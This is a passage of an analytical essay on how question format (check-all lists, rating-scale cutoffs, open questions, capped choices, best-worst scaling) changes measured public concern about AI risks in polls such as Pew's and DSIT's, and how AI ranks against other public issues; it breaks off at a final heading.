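| False information or privacy | Privacy | False information | False information |
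| Job loss or privacy | Privacy | Privacy | Job loss |
| Job loss or loss of control | Job loss | Job loss | Loss of control |
| Privacy or loss of control | – | Privacy | Loss of control |

False information and job loss are the only pair of risks with a clear and consistent order across the polls, with people more worried about false information. Dupont and colleagues found the same order in 2024, when Americans were most familiar with the risk of unemployment but most worried about misinformation.

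The open question causes most of the disagreement. Without it, the surveys differ only in how they order false information and privacy, which were four or five points apart in both. People who rate privacy highly or tick it on a list rarely name it as their main reason for thinking AI is risky, as we would expect if privacy is a common worry but a secondary one for most people.

Some of the agreement between ratings and lists is weak evidence. In Clearer Thinking's survey, job loss ranked only three places above loss of control, and neighbouring concerns often had overlapping margins of error. On the paper version of DSIT's list, inaccurate information and privacy were the first two items and loss of control was the last. If people favoured early items, this order would have inflated support for the two most popular concerns. The overall effect would be small if the online version shuffled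 its items, because only about 11% of people answered on paper.

European surveys also disagree about privacy and false information. In a European Commission (2026) survey on what holds people back from using AI, 39% chose privacy or data protection, 36% inaccurate information and 32% ethical issues or misuse. The shares total more than 100%, so people could evidently give more than one answer. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) dates the survey to February and March 2026.

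In an autumn 2025 survey, false content seems to have worried more Europeans than poor data protection did. Evangelical Focus' *7 in 10 Europeans ‘highly worried’ about disinformation and fake AI-created content* reports that concern about poor protection of personal data was above 60% in southern and eastern Europe and somewhat lower elsewhere. The question format didn't necessarily reverse the order, since someone may avoid a chatbot because of privacy and still think fake videos are a bigger danger to society.

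### What came before the open question

The leading answers to Pew's open question may owe something to the questions that came before it. In the questionnaire that Pew Research Center (2025) published, respondents had already answered three sets of questions on related subjects:

| Earlier question | Related reason for rating the risks as high | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that people's ability to do things on their own will get worse? | AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
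| Can you tell whether AI made a picture, video or text? | AI makes information less accurate, including by making it hard to tell what is real | 18% |
| How much control do you have over AI in your life? | Humans may lose control of AI | 17% |

These were the three most common categories of reasons. The earlier AI questions didn't mention job loss or privacy, which scored 9% and 3%. As with the Monetary Control Bill, these questions could have brought some subjects to mind but not others.

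Pew may also have asked about these subjects because it already knew that people cared about them, in which case they might have been the most common answers anyway. Asking a random half of the sample the open question first would show how much the earlier questions affected the answers. Until someone does that, the finding that people name loss of control more often than job loss when they answer in their own words rests on one questionnaire in which earlier questions had just raised the subject of control.

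The categories add up to about 129%, including the 16% who gave no answer, so some people's answers must have counted in more than one category.

### Different questions to the same people

Some surveys measured similar worries in more than one format. Comparisons within these surveys are better evidence about the effect of format than comparisons between surveys, because the sample and date are the same.

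In Pew's June 2025 survey, 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people less able to do things on their own. When Pew asked those who rated AI's risks as high for their main reason, 22% said that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. That is about 13% of all adults, 38 points below the share who were concerned. The two questions cover almost the same worry, but the first measures how many people feel it strongly and the second how many give it as a main reason for rating the risks as high.

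DSIT measured concern about false content twice. On the check-all list, 64% selected the spread of false or misleading information and 62% selected intentionally misleading images or videos. Later in the survey, 57% were "very concerned" about harmful AI-generated content and another 31% were "somewhat concerned". The check-all figures are closer to the 57% who were very concerned than to the 88% who were at least somewhat concerned, which supports the idea that people tick a box mainly when they feel strongly. However, the later question began with a statement that AI can be used to mislead. It also covered both kinds of false content at once, so some of the 88% may have ticked only one of the two boxes.

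DSIT also asked respondents whether they agreed that the government needed to legislate on particular problems. Seventy-one percent agreed that legislation was needed to prevent AI from replacing jobs, and the same share agreed that it was needed to reduce bias in AI systems. On the check-all list, the share selecting job loss was at least six points higher than the share selecting bias. It takes less concern to agree that a law is needed than to tick a problem as a worry, and acquiescence may have raised both legislation figures.

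In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but 86% were at least somewhat concerned about job loss. At least 22% were therefore concerned without predicting a fall in the number of jobs. They may have thought a fall was possible but not the most likely outcome, or they may have worried about particular jobs. Expectations varied by occupation, with 73% expecting fewer jobs for cashiers but only 33% expecting fewer for truck drivers.

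British figures on jobs also vary with the question. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impacts and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates. The second figure is close to the 63% who ticked job loss on DSIT's list. But in *Public attitudes to data and AI*, 40% expected a negative impact on job opportunities for themselves and their families. That question was about people's own households, and the survey took place more than a year earlier, so the lower figure doesn't show that ratings produce less concern than lists.

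### Moving the cutoff on a rating scale

The table shows how three possible cutoffs change the published shares for the seven risks in Pew's 2024 survey.

| Risk | "Extremely" only | "Extremely" or "very" | At least "somewhat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI to impersonate others | 49% | 78% | 94% |
| Misuse of personal information | 40% | 70% | 93% |
| Inaccurate information | 34% | 66% | 92% |
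| Less connection between people | 30% | 57% | 85% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 29% | 58% | 88% |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 29% | 55% | 85% |
| Job loss | 28% | 56% | 86% |

Pew published the middle column as high concern. By that cutoff, just over half of Americans were worried about losing jobs to AI. The stricter cutoff gives about a quarter, and the looser one gives nearly nine in ten. The top three risks stay in the same order at every cutoff. Job loss moves from last to sixth, then to fifth, but the differences among the bottom four are too small to mean much.

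The loosest cutoff also makes the risks look more alike. Nine points separate the first from the last, compared with 23 in the middle column. The European Parliament's *Irish optimism shines despite global challenges in new EU survey* reported similarly close figures for the share of Irish people who were "highly worried" about four risks to information and communication. Disinformation, AI-generated fake content, poor data protection and corporate control of social media all scored between 73% and 76%. People may have found them equally worrying, or some may have given every item the same answer.

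Scales that seem alike can also give different results. Pew and Anthropic both asked Americans to rate their concern or worry about job loss on a five-point scale. In Pew's survey, 86% were at least "somewhat" concerned, while in Anthropic's, 64% were at least "somewhat" worried. On Pew's scale, "somewhat" was the middle point, with "not too concerned" and "not at all concerned" below it. Anthropic's scale had only one answer below "somewhat worried". People may take the middle of a scale to mean an ordinary level of worry, which would make "somewhat" easier to choose in Pew's version. The surveys also differed in wording, date and sample, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the scale.

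The cutoff for counting people as concerned can change whether one group seems more worried than another. In DSIT's survey, 52% of people aged 85 or over were very concerned about harmful AI-generated content, compared with 38% of those aged 16 to 19. When people who were "somewhat concerned" are included, the shares are 75% and 77%, and the two groups look about equally worried.

Some gaps between groups are too large to be mostly a matter of how each group uses the response scale. In Pew's surveys, 56% of the public and 25% of 1,013 AI experts were highly concerned about job loss, while 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information. Both groups used the same scale. If the experts had only been more reluctant to choose its upper points, a smaller share of them than of the public should have reported high concern about inaccurate information too.

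### One general worry or sixteen separate ones?

Clearer Thinking's respondents who worried more about one AI risk tended to worry more about the others. Every pair of the 16 concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Travis M. concluded that people have an overall level of concern about AI.

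That result depends on the format. For a ranking of 16 items, the formula given earlier gives an average correlation of −0.07. If Clearer Thinking had asked the same people to rank their concerns, the data would not have shown the general worry.

The 0.48 correlation could reflect real anxiety about AI, some people's habit of using the top of the scale for everything, or both. Asking people to also rate worries unrelated to AI, such as crime or the weather, could help separate these explanations. If people who rated those worries higher also rated AI risks higher, the habit, or a generally anxious temperament, would explain part of the correlation.

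The study included a small experiment on wording. About half of the respondents saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples. The longer version raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Travis M. took this as reassurance that extra detail is unlikely to skew surveys much.

The experiment supports that conclusion only for detail added to an already fairly alarming definition. Even the short definition of misinformation mentioned swarms of bots and damage to democracy, while Pew asked only about "people getting inaccurate information from AI". The experiment didn't test whether a definition raises more concern than a bare phrase like Pew's.

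The study's top three concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, but this ranking also depends on what was on the list. The list had no separate item for the misuse of personal information, which came second in Pew's survey. It also left out the environmental effects of data centers, which became a more prominent subject during the study.

### Putting a cap on DSIT's list

DSIT named six concerns as the most common: inaccurate information (74%), privacy and security (69%), false or misleading information (64%), job loss (63%), misleading images or videos (62%) and harm to creative or critical thinking (57%). These add up to 389%, so people ticked almost four of these six on average.

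If DSIT had let each person choose at most three concerns, the shares for all the concerns could have totaled at most 97% × 3 = 291%, since 3% of people had no concerns. Even if nobody had chosen any of the other seven concerns, the average share for the top six would have fallen from 65% to 49%.

How far job loss would have fallen depends on how often people ticked the other seven concerns, none of which can have scored above 57%. If every item kept the same proportion of its ticks, the result would lie between these two extremes:

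job loss, if nobody had ticked the other seven = 63% × 291 / 389 = 47%

job loss, if 57% had ticked each of the other seven = 63% × 291 / 788 = 23%

The cap would therefore lower the measured share worried about job loss by 16 to 40 points, even if nobody's opinion changed. The actual drop could fall outside this range, because a cap doesn't usually affect all items equally. In the 1980 experiment on children's qualities, the least popular items lost the most.

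A cap on the number of choices would also complicate measuring worries about false information, because three of DSIT's top six concerns are about it: inaccurate information, false or misleading information, and misleading images or videos. On a check-all list, someone worried about all three can tick each one. With three choices, that person would have none left for job loss or privacy. With only one choice, people worried about false information could split their votes among the three items and let job loss come first.

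*Public attitudes to data and AI* shows another difficulty with capped lists. People chose the areas where they thought it was most important for governments to manage AI carefully. Healthcare was the most common choice, with 29% putting it in their top three, followed by the military (26%) and banking and finance (25%). Yet 52% of the same sample expected AI to have a positive impact on healthcare. Many people probably chose healthcare because mistakes there would be serious, not because they expected AI to do harm, so describing it as the public's "top AI concern" would get their view almost backwards.

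### Comparing risks with benefits

Comparing fears with hopes is fair only if the pollster measured both in the same way. Among the surveys above that covered both, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* and Pew's open questions used the same format for both, while Anthropic's survey and Pew's 2024 ratings used different formats.

Question format makes it hard to tell from Pew's 2024 results whether fear of AI's effect on jobs outweighs hope for its effect on medical care. The report has 56% highly concerned about job loss, but the concern scale had no positive side. The question about medical care let people choose a positive impact, a negative impact, an equal mix or "not sure". On that question, 44% expected a positive impact and 38% chose one of the last two options.

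Pew also used this two-sided scale for AI's effect on how people do their jobs. Thirty-six percent expected a negative impact, eight points below the share who expected a positive impact on medical care. "How people do their jobs" isn't the same as job loss, which may account for part of the reversal. Hope isn't always more common than pessimism on this scale, since 50% expected a negative impact on the news people get.

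The British ratings favoured medical care more clearly. Fifty-two percent expected a positive impact on healthcare, while 44% expected a negative impact on the trustworthiness of online news and 40% on jobs. On DSIT's check-all lists, the order was reversed, with job loss at least 23 points ahead of better diagnosis and treatment. Opinion of AI may have worsened in the more than a year between the two surveys, but a change of that size in the gap probably has other causes too.

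DSIT's lists of concerns and benefits each had 13 items and no limit on how many people could tick, so the format can't have favoured the risks in the usual way. Even so, 74% of respondents ticked the most common concern and only 47% ticked the most common benefit. Eleven percent saw no benefits, while 3% had no concerns. British people may well have felt more worried than hopeful, but the wording also made concerns easier to tick. Several concerns were only possibilities, such as "Information might be inaccurate" and "Technology might be biased", while most benefits were plain claims, such as "Reduced human error/human bias". A person who is unsure about AI can tick a possibility more readily than a plain claim, so matching the lists' format and length doesn't help much if their wording differs in this way.

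Pew's open questions about risks and benefits had almost identical wording, but Pew put the risk question only to the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high, and the benefit question only to the 25% who rated the benefits as high. The 13% of the benefit group who named health, medicine or science were therefore about 3% of all adults, while the 17% of the risk group who named human control were about 10%. Comparing 13% with 17% would make the two answers look much closer than they were.

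### How much of the published data depends on format?

The AI SHARE database contains 1,872 questions from 218 studies, but they date from 2014 to 2023, so it can't show how common each question format is in the polls compared here. A small count of recent surveys gives a rough estimate.

Nine surveys since mid-2024 have covered specific effects of AI in general: two by Pew, two by the UK government, and one each by Clearer Thinking, Anthropic, Politico, Ipsos and the European Commission. Six used a list, a single choice or an open question for at least some of their results. The published results of the other three (Pew's 2024 survey, Clearer Thinking's and Ipsos's) came from ratings. In all nine, then, the reported share of people worried about a risk depends on the design of a list, the coding of open answers or the cutoff on a scale. The nine include several of the largest AI polls but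 aren't a random sample, so other polls may not have this problem.

The size of the effect depends on which formats we compare:

| Change of format | Likely effect on the share | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| From a check-all list to item-by-item questions | 8 to 25 points higher | Experiments on misfortunes and on ways to reduce poverty |
| Counting "somewhat concerned" as well as "very" and "extremely" | 16 to 30 points higher | Pew's seven risks |
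| From DSIT's check-all list to a cap of three | 16 to 40 points lower for job loss | Arithmetic, if every item keeps the same proportion of its ticks |
| From a rating to an open question | 38 points lower | One worry in Pew's June 2025 survey |

The second row is the most certain because it only adds up the same answers differently. The first is the least certain because its experiments weren't about AI. Adding its 8 to 25 points to DSIT's 63% for job loss suggests that 71% to 88% would say yes if asked about job loss separately. The 25-point increase can't apply to every item, since it would raise the 74% for inaccurate information to 99%, which is implausible when 3% had no concerns at all.

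Changing the question format could plausibly move the published share of people who express a typical worry by about 10 to 40 percentage points. That is much more than the sampling error in any of these surveys, and more than most changes over time that pollsters report. The ranking of the risks depends less on format, at least between ratings and check-all lists.

Comparing surveys can't narrow this range, because country, date, wording and sample also differ. Even a small gap between two polls doesn't prove that format had no effect. In Pew's 2024 ratings, 56% of American respondents reported high concern about job loss, and more than a year later 63% of British respondents ticked it on DSIT's list. A real rise in worry could have hidden a large drop caused by the list format, or British and American opinion could differ by more than seven points in either direction.

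## How AI ranks against other public problems

Worry about AI looks strongest when a pollster asks about AI alone. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an autumn poll by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Besides the 64% in the title, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. None of these questions required respondents to compare AI with other problems, so a person could call AI important without saying that health care matters less.

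### The most important problem

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open question by telephone: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 26% named the government or poor leadership and 17% named the cost of living. AI has no category of its own, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1%.

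In July, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, and fewer than six gave an answer in that category, which rounds to 0%. A few more answers would be enough to raise the rounded figure to 1%, so the 1% in September isn't evidence of a rise.

The technology category may miss some worries about AI. Someone who expects AI to take their job might say "unemployment", and someone angry about the electricity that data centers use might say "the cost of living". But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in July. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would have been below 2%.

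### Lists of voting issues

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, several pollsters asked voters for their single top issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 48% of registered voters named the cost of living.

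AI isn't among the eight issues in Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026). The shares of voters choosing those issues add up to 95%, so at most 5% could have chosen AI. If AI wasn't offered as an option, voters who cared most about it had to choose another issue or give no real answer.

Many more voters name AI as an important issue when they can name several. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from October 8–12. When asked about the most important issues for their vote, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so respondents named more than three of the five issues on average.

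| Poll in 2026 | Answer counted | AI | Economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | 85% (economy) |
| The Argument, June | One of their two top issues | 6% | – |
| Gallup, September | Most important problem, in their own words | 1% (all technology) | 17% (cost of living) |

The economy's share also falls when people must choose a single top issue. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew the economy was very important to their vote. That is about twice the share who chose it as their top issue in the AP poll. AI's share falls by far more than half, much as the shares for the least popular items did in the 1980 experiment on children's qualities.

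Gallup also asked about a local effect of AI, the construction of data centers. In October, 30% of registered voters rated it extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Comparing parties on this scale is risky. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats gave most issues more importance than Republicans did, so a higher Democratic rating for an AI issue wouldn't show that Democrats rank it higher among their priorities.

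### Is the concern shallow?

Some people read AI's low rank as a sign that concern about it is shallow. They argue that people who really thought AI might end humanity wouldn't need a pollster to remind them. An April 2023 survey of 2,444 American adults by the research organization Rethink Priorities supports this view. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, even though YouGov had recently found 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

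Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it had no figures for daily worry about other issues. Perhaps most people rarely worry about nuclear war either, but few would call their concern about it shallow.

The usual objection to an open question with one answer is that it hides people's second and third priorities. Gallup reduces this effect slightly by recording more than one problem if people offer them. But the July answers add up to 133%, or about 1.3 per person, so the results still leave out most people's second priority.

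AP-NORC gave people more room in December 2025, when it asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) gives the results for broad areas, which can be set beside Gallup's from January:

| Problem | Gallup, most important problem | AP-NORC, up to five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Economic issues | 28% | About 70% |
| Immigration | 10% | 44% |
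| Health care | 5% | 41% |

The questions differed in wording and the categories may not match exactly, but the number of answers allowed probably explains much of the gap. Health care seems to be a second or third priority for a great many people, so Gallup's 5% is a very poor measure of how concerned they are about it. Nobody in Gallup's July survey named Social Security, the US public pension system, but that doesn't mean cutting it would be politically safe.

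I think the reply is right about what open questions miss, but it only partly explains AI's low ranking. Health care's share was eight times as large when people could list five problems. If technology's share had grown by the same factor from its January level of under 0.5%, it would still have been under 4%.

The 35% in AP-NORC's October survey fits this pattern. Suppose each of those people also counted five other issues among the most important, and an open question drew one of the six at random. About 6% of respondents would then name AI, not 1%. So people who call AI important tend to rank it below the other issues, don't think of it until they see it on a list, or both. They could still be seriously worried about AI but more worried about something else, such as rent.

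Answers to open-ended questions also follow the news. In AP-NORC's yearly question, mentions of abortion or women's rights fell from 16% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. Mentions of immigration in Gallup's polling fell from 20% in February 2026 to 8% in May. It is unlikely that so many people stopped caring about immigration within three months. A low figure for AI reflects current attention, and one widely reported accident could change it quickly.

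### AI among fifteen global risks

Another way to compare AI with other public problems is to have people rate it alongside other dangers, as Zhang and Dafoe did in their 2018 survey. They defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population. Each person saw five risks, one at a time, drawn at random from a list of fifteen. For each risk, people estimated the chance that it would occur within ten years, then rated its impact from minimal (0) to catastrophic (4). The wording is in *Appendix B*, and the averages below come from *Appendix C*.

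| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather events | 65% | 2.73 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

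AI tied for the lowest likelihood of the fifteen risks and had the second-lowest impact. People rated each risk separately, so the other items had little direct effect on the 45%, but they did determine AI's rank. Major earthquakes and storms happen every decade, so harm from almost any new technology would look unlikely beside them. If Zhang and Dafoe had replaced natural disasters and extreme weather with two much rarer risks, such as asteroid strikes, AI would probably have moved up two places even if people had rated it the same.

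Some of the other items also overlap with AI. A person who feared that criminals would use AI to break into banks could express that fear under "cyber attacks". Later in the same survey, people estimated the chance that each of 13 specific AI problems would affect large numbers of people around the world. Surveillance and digital manipulation both averaged 71%, and even the lowest two, bias in criminal justice and the failure of critical AI systems, averaged 58%. So on average, people rated every specific problem as more likely than "harmful consequences of AI" in general.

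"Large numbers of people" is a lower bar than a tenth of humanity, which must explain part of that difference. Specific problems are also easier to imagine. Either way, AI ranked near the bottom in 2018 partly because of how the list described it. Wording mattered for climate change too. "Failure to address climate change" had the lowest average impact of all, while "extreme weather events" came well above it.

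The averages also hide how divided people were about AI. About 15% thought the harm from AI would be catastrophic, the same share as for a global recession. But 22% expected AI's impact to be minimal or minor, compared with 9% for a recession, which pulled AI's average down.

These ratings are now mainly of historical interest. People gave them four years before ChatGPT's release and less than two years before COVID-19, and they ranked infectious disease only twelfth for likelihood. By 2026, AI had become familiar enough for AP-NORC to ask about it alongside the economy and a war. That is some evidence of AI's place in politics, but it doesn't show where AI would now rank among the fifteen risks.

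### The most likely cause of extinction

In its 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. AI, with 4%, also ranked below asteroid impacts and pandemics (8%).

The same people also rated the chance of extinction from AI on its own, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years. Only 4% had chosen AI as the likeliest cause, so at least 18% saw a real danger from AI but a greater one from something else. A YouGov survey from about the same time asked people to rate each cause separately, without specifying a time frame, and 44% thought extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. AI ranked below asteroids in both formats, but its share was eleven times as high when people rated each cause separately as when they chose only one.

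Because respondents could choose only one cause, AI's percentage, like its rank, depends on which other causes were listed. If nuclear war had been left off and the people who chose it had split among the remaining answers in the same proportions as everyone else, AI would have risen to about 7%. The causes also overlap, so someone who expects an AI system to start a nuclear war has to choose between AI and nuclear war.

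Even the difference between the parties may have come from the list. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, and some of the Republicans who didn't choose it seem to have chosen AI instead. When YouGov asked separately about concern in 2023, liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned, so Republicans probably weren't twice as worried about AI.

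Since then, YouGov has found a large rise in concern about extinction among liberals and almost none among conservatives. But a new survey with the 2023 list might still show few Democrats choosing AI, because many would still choose climate change. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 16% chose robots and AI, but people could choose three causes from a longer list, so the result doesn't show that AI's share has quadrupled since 2023.

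General opinion of AI was also more favorable in Rethink Priorities' survey, where 48% expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, the figures were 34% and 55%. The samples and questions differed too much to measure the change precisely, but the 4% figure comes from a time when people were probably less alarmed by AI.

### What a legislator or campaigner can use

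A legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill learns most from questions about AI alone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, EconoTimes reports. That suggests voting for such standards carries little risk with the public, though support could shrink once opponents campaigned against a particular bill. The poll doesn't show that voters would notice or reward the vote.

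A legislator choosing what to campaign on needs to know how AI ranks against other issues. A party with room for three promises on a leaflet has little reason to include AI if only 6% of voters place it in their top two. Congressional staff seem to have reached this view early. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Of those staffers, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centers. That 6% is a share of staffers, not their estimate of how many voters care about AI. Even if staffers are right to leave AI out of the top three, voters may still want it regulated.

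Readiness to act is harder to measure. When 30% of respondents rate data centers extremely important to their vote, we don't know how many would change their vote over the issue. Some may already support a candidate who agrees with them, and others may find that no candidate does. Fortune reports that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to switch, even if they are very concerned about it.

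Campaigners may find it easier to mobilize people around local disputes than around general worry about AI, because a planned building gives people a decision to influence and a meeting to attend. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building an AI data center in their community and 21% supported it. But opposing a data center in a poll takes much less effort than turning up to stop one, so campaigners would learn more from meeting attendance than from the poll.

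## Question designs that allow comparison and inform decisions

Pollsters should decide what they want to find out before they choose a question format. If they want to know how many people worry about each AI risk, they should ask about the risks separately. To find out which risk worries people most, or what people would give up to reduce a risk, they need other designs.

### Counting how many people are worried

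Item-by-item questions, which Pew prefers, work well for counting how many people have each worry because every respondent has to answer for every item. But a "yes" can mean anything from slight unease to dread. More specific answer options help. For example, a pollster could ask, "In the past month, how often have you worried about losing work to AI?" and offer "never", "once or twice", "about once a week" and "most days". These answers mean roughly the same thing to everyone, although they measure how often a worry comes to mind rather than how bad the person thinks the outcome would be.

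A scale with every point labelled can still be ambiguous if the labels overlap. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) measured concern about eight possible outcomes of AI with seven labelled answers. The fourth was "moderately concerned" and the fifth was "concerned". Some people would probably reverse those two, so a cutoff between them would be hard to interpret.

Questions should also have a "not sure" option. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of the questions in the AI SHARE database included an "I don't know" option. Pollsters should include people who choose it when calculating percentages. If 40% of respondents are worried, 40% aren't and 20% aren't sure, leaving out the last group raises the worried share to 50%.

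An invented item can help detect respondents who say yes carelessly. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about a politician who didn't exist. An AI poll could similarly include a made-up product.

Answering a long series of separate questions tires people, so *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) showed each person a random 15 of 71 AI scenarios. Asking each person fewer questions makes the estimates less precise. If 1,000 people each answer 15 of 71 questions, each question gets about 211 answers, and the margin of error for a result near 50% is 6.7 points, compared with 3.1 if everyone answered every question. Randomizing the question order spreads any remaining fatigue evenly across the questions.

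### Finding out what worries people most

Ratings don't reliably rank concerns of similar strength. A commenter on *What concerns people about AI*, a post about Clearer Thinking's study of 16 AI concerns, noted that several concerns had average scores between 2.5 and 2.7 and might rank differently in a larger sample.

*Best-worst scaling* avoids this bunching by making people compare items. Each screen shows a set of usually four or five items, and people pick the most and the least worrying, then repeat this with other sets from the same list. According to *Introduction and overview of the book*, from a volume about the method, Finn and Louviere showed in 1992 how to use it in opinion polling, using public concern about food safety as an example. They found little concern about food safety, although earlier polls had suggested the opposite.

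For example, a pollster could show the hundred people from the first section five screens, each leaving out a different one of the five possible worries. Each of the sixty people who worry most about job loss will pick it as the most worrying item on the four screens where it appears, and will pick misinformation on the fifth. They will pick bias as the least worrying item four times and loss of control once. Subtracting an item's "least" picks from its "most" picks gives it a score from −4 to +4.

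| Risk | Score from each of the 60 | Score from each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | +1 | +4 | +2.2 |
| Job loss | +4 | −4 | +0.8 |
| Privacy | 0 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Loss of control | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Bias | −4 | 0 | −2.4 |

Best-worst scaling ranks loss of control above bias, which matches people's average concern about each risk. Asking people to choose exactly three risks from a list does not produce this ranking.

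In the example, job loss and privacy have similar averages. But most people consider job loss the worst risk and the rest consider it the least worrying, while nobody feels strongly about privacy. Pollsters should therefore publish the "most" and "least" picks as well as the average. *Measuring What Matters*, by the British think tank Labour Together, found a real case of this. Immigration came near the top when people chose three issues from a list. With best-worst scaling, people often picked it as either the most or the least important issue, and economic issues came out firmly ahead.

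Best-worst scores don't show how worried anyone is. If all hundred people became half as worried about everything, the table would stay the same. Even someone with no worries about AI has to pick one item as the most worrying.

For longer lists, researchers balance the sets so that every item appears equally often. *Time-dependent, patient-centered perceptions of quality measures for total joint arthroplasty* compared 13 outcomes of joint replacement using 13 sets of four. Each outcome appeared four times, and each pair appeared once. The same design would work for DSIT's list of 13 concerns about AI.

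Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, compared best-worst scaling with ranking in three experiments. Both methods gave similar orders overall, but best-worst answers were more consistent than rankings when people repeated the task, even a few minutes later. Best-worst scaling was also better at separating items in the middle of a list, where formats tend to disagree most. *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, a randomised trial in which panel members either rated or ranked items, found fairly high agreement on the top items but significant discrepancies from seventh place down. Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a person can misread an item the same way twice.

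None of the AI polls in earlier sections used best-worst scaling, but a study of AI experts shows why a better measure of priorities would be useful. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose, from a list of 24 AI risks, the three that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this question and 20th when experts rated severity. All the experts chose from the full list, but they rated severity only for risks in their own field, so the different results could come from who answered as well as from the format.

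### What "most worrying" means

A person can think one problem is worse than another but less urgent. Lauderdale and Blumenau (2023), in *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, tested this in Britain and the United States by showing people two of 41 problems at a time. Some had to say which was worse, others which was a worse problem in their country, and others which their government should give higher priority to fixing.

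Lauderdale and Blumenau describe the difference between the first two questions with a simple formula:

badness for society = number of cases × average badness of each case

A murder is worse than one person's experience of inflation, but inflation affects everyone, so it can be the worse problem for a country. Whether the government should act also depends on whether it can help.

American liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which individual events were worse, but the two groups' views on which problems were worse for the country, or more urgent for the government, were only weakly correlated. A poll could therefore find that Americans agree or disagree about AI risks depending on which question it used. Asking which risks the government should deal with first is more useful to a legislator than asking which risks worry people most.

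Pollsters also need to decide whether respondents should consider how likely each outcome is. *Outcome preferences of older people with multiple chronic conditions and hypertension* asked people which of several health problems would worry them most and least if it happened. A question about AI worded this way would measure how bad people think each outcome would be. They might then rank human extinction as most worrying even if they all thought it very unlikely.

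### Counting and ranking in two steps

Pollsters who want to know both how many people have a worry and how important it is to them can ask about each item separately, then have people rank only the items they said yes to. In the hundred-person example, 60% would say they worry about loss of control, and all of them would rank it last of their four worries. Publishing both results would prevent the misleading claims that most people consider loss of control a priority or that nobody worries about it.

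YouGov used to use a similar method, in which respondents rated the importance of each issue, then chose the most important of those they had rated equally, according to its *Most important issues facing the US*. In June 2025, YouGov replaced this with a single list of all the issues. The old version took more work, but people chose their top issue only after considering each one.

The second step also has problems. A person who said yes to all 13 concerns would have to rank them all, so the pollster might ask for only the top three. Some people will rank at random, which pollsters can partly correct for with a control question, as Atsusaka and Kim did. Any automatic yeses from the first step also carry over into the ranking.

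Results from the second step can also mislead if readers don't know whom they describe. *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* reports a South Korean survey about AI in health care in which 54% named disclosure of personal health information as a top-three concern. That is 54% of the 3.1% of respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect, or about 1.7% of the whole sample.

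Asking for a first and second choice is a quicker way to get part of a ranking. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose the biggest issue facing the United States from 16 options and then the second biggest from the rest. Only 1% chose AI first and 3% chose it second, compared with 29% and 17% for the cost of living. AI's low rank therefore isn't only a result of limiting voters to one choice, but the two questions don't measure how many would have put AI third.

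### What people would give up

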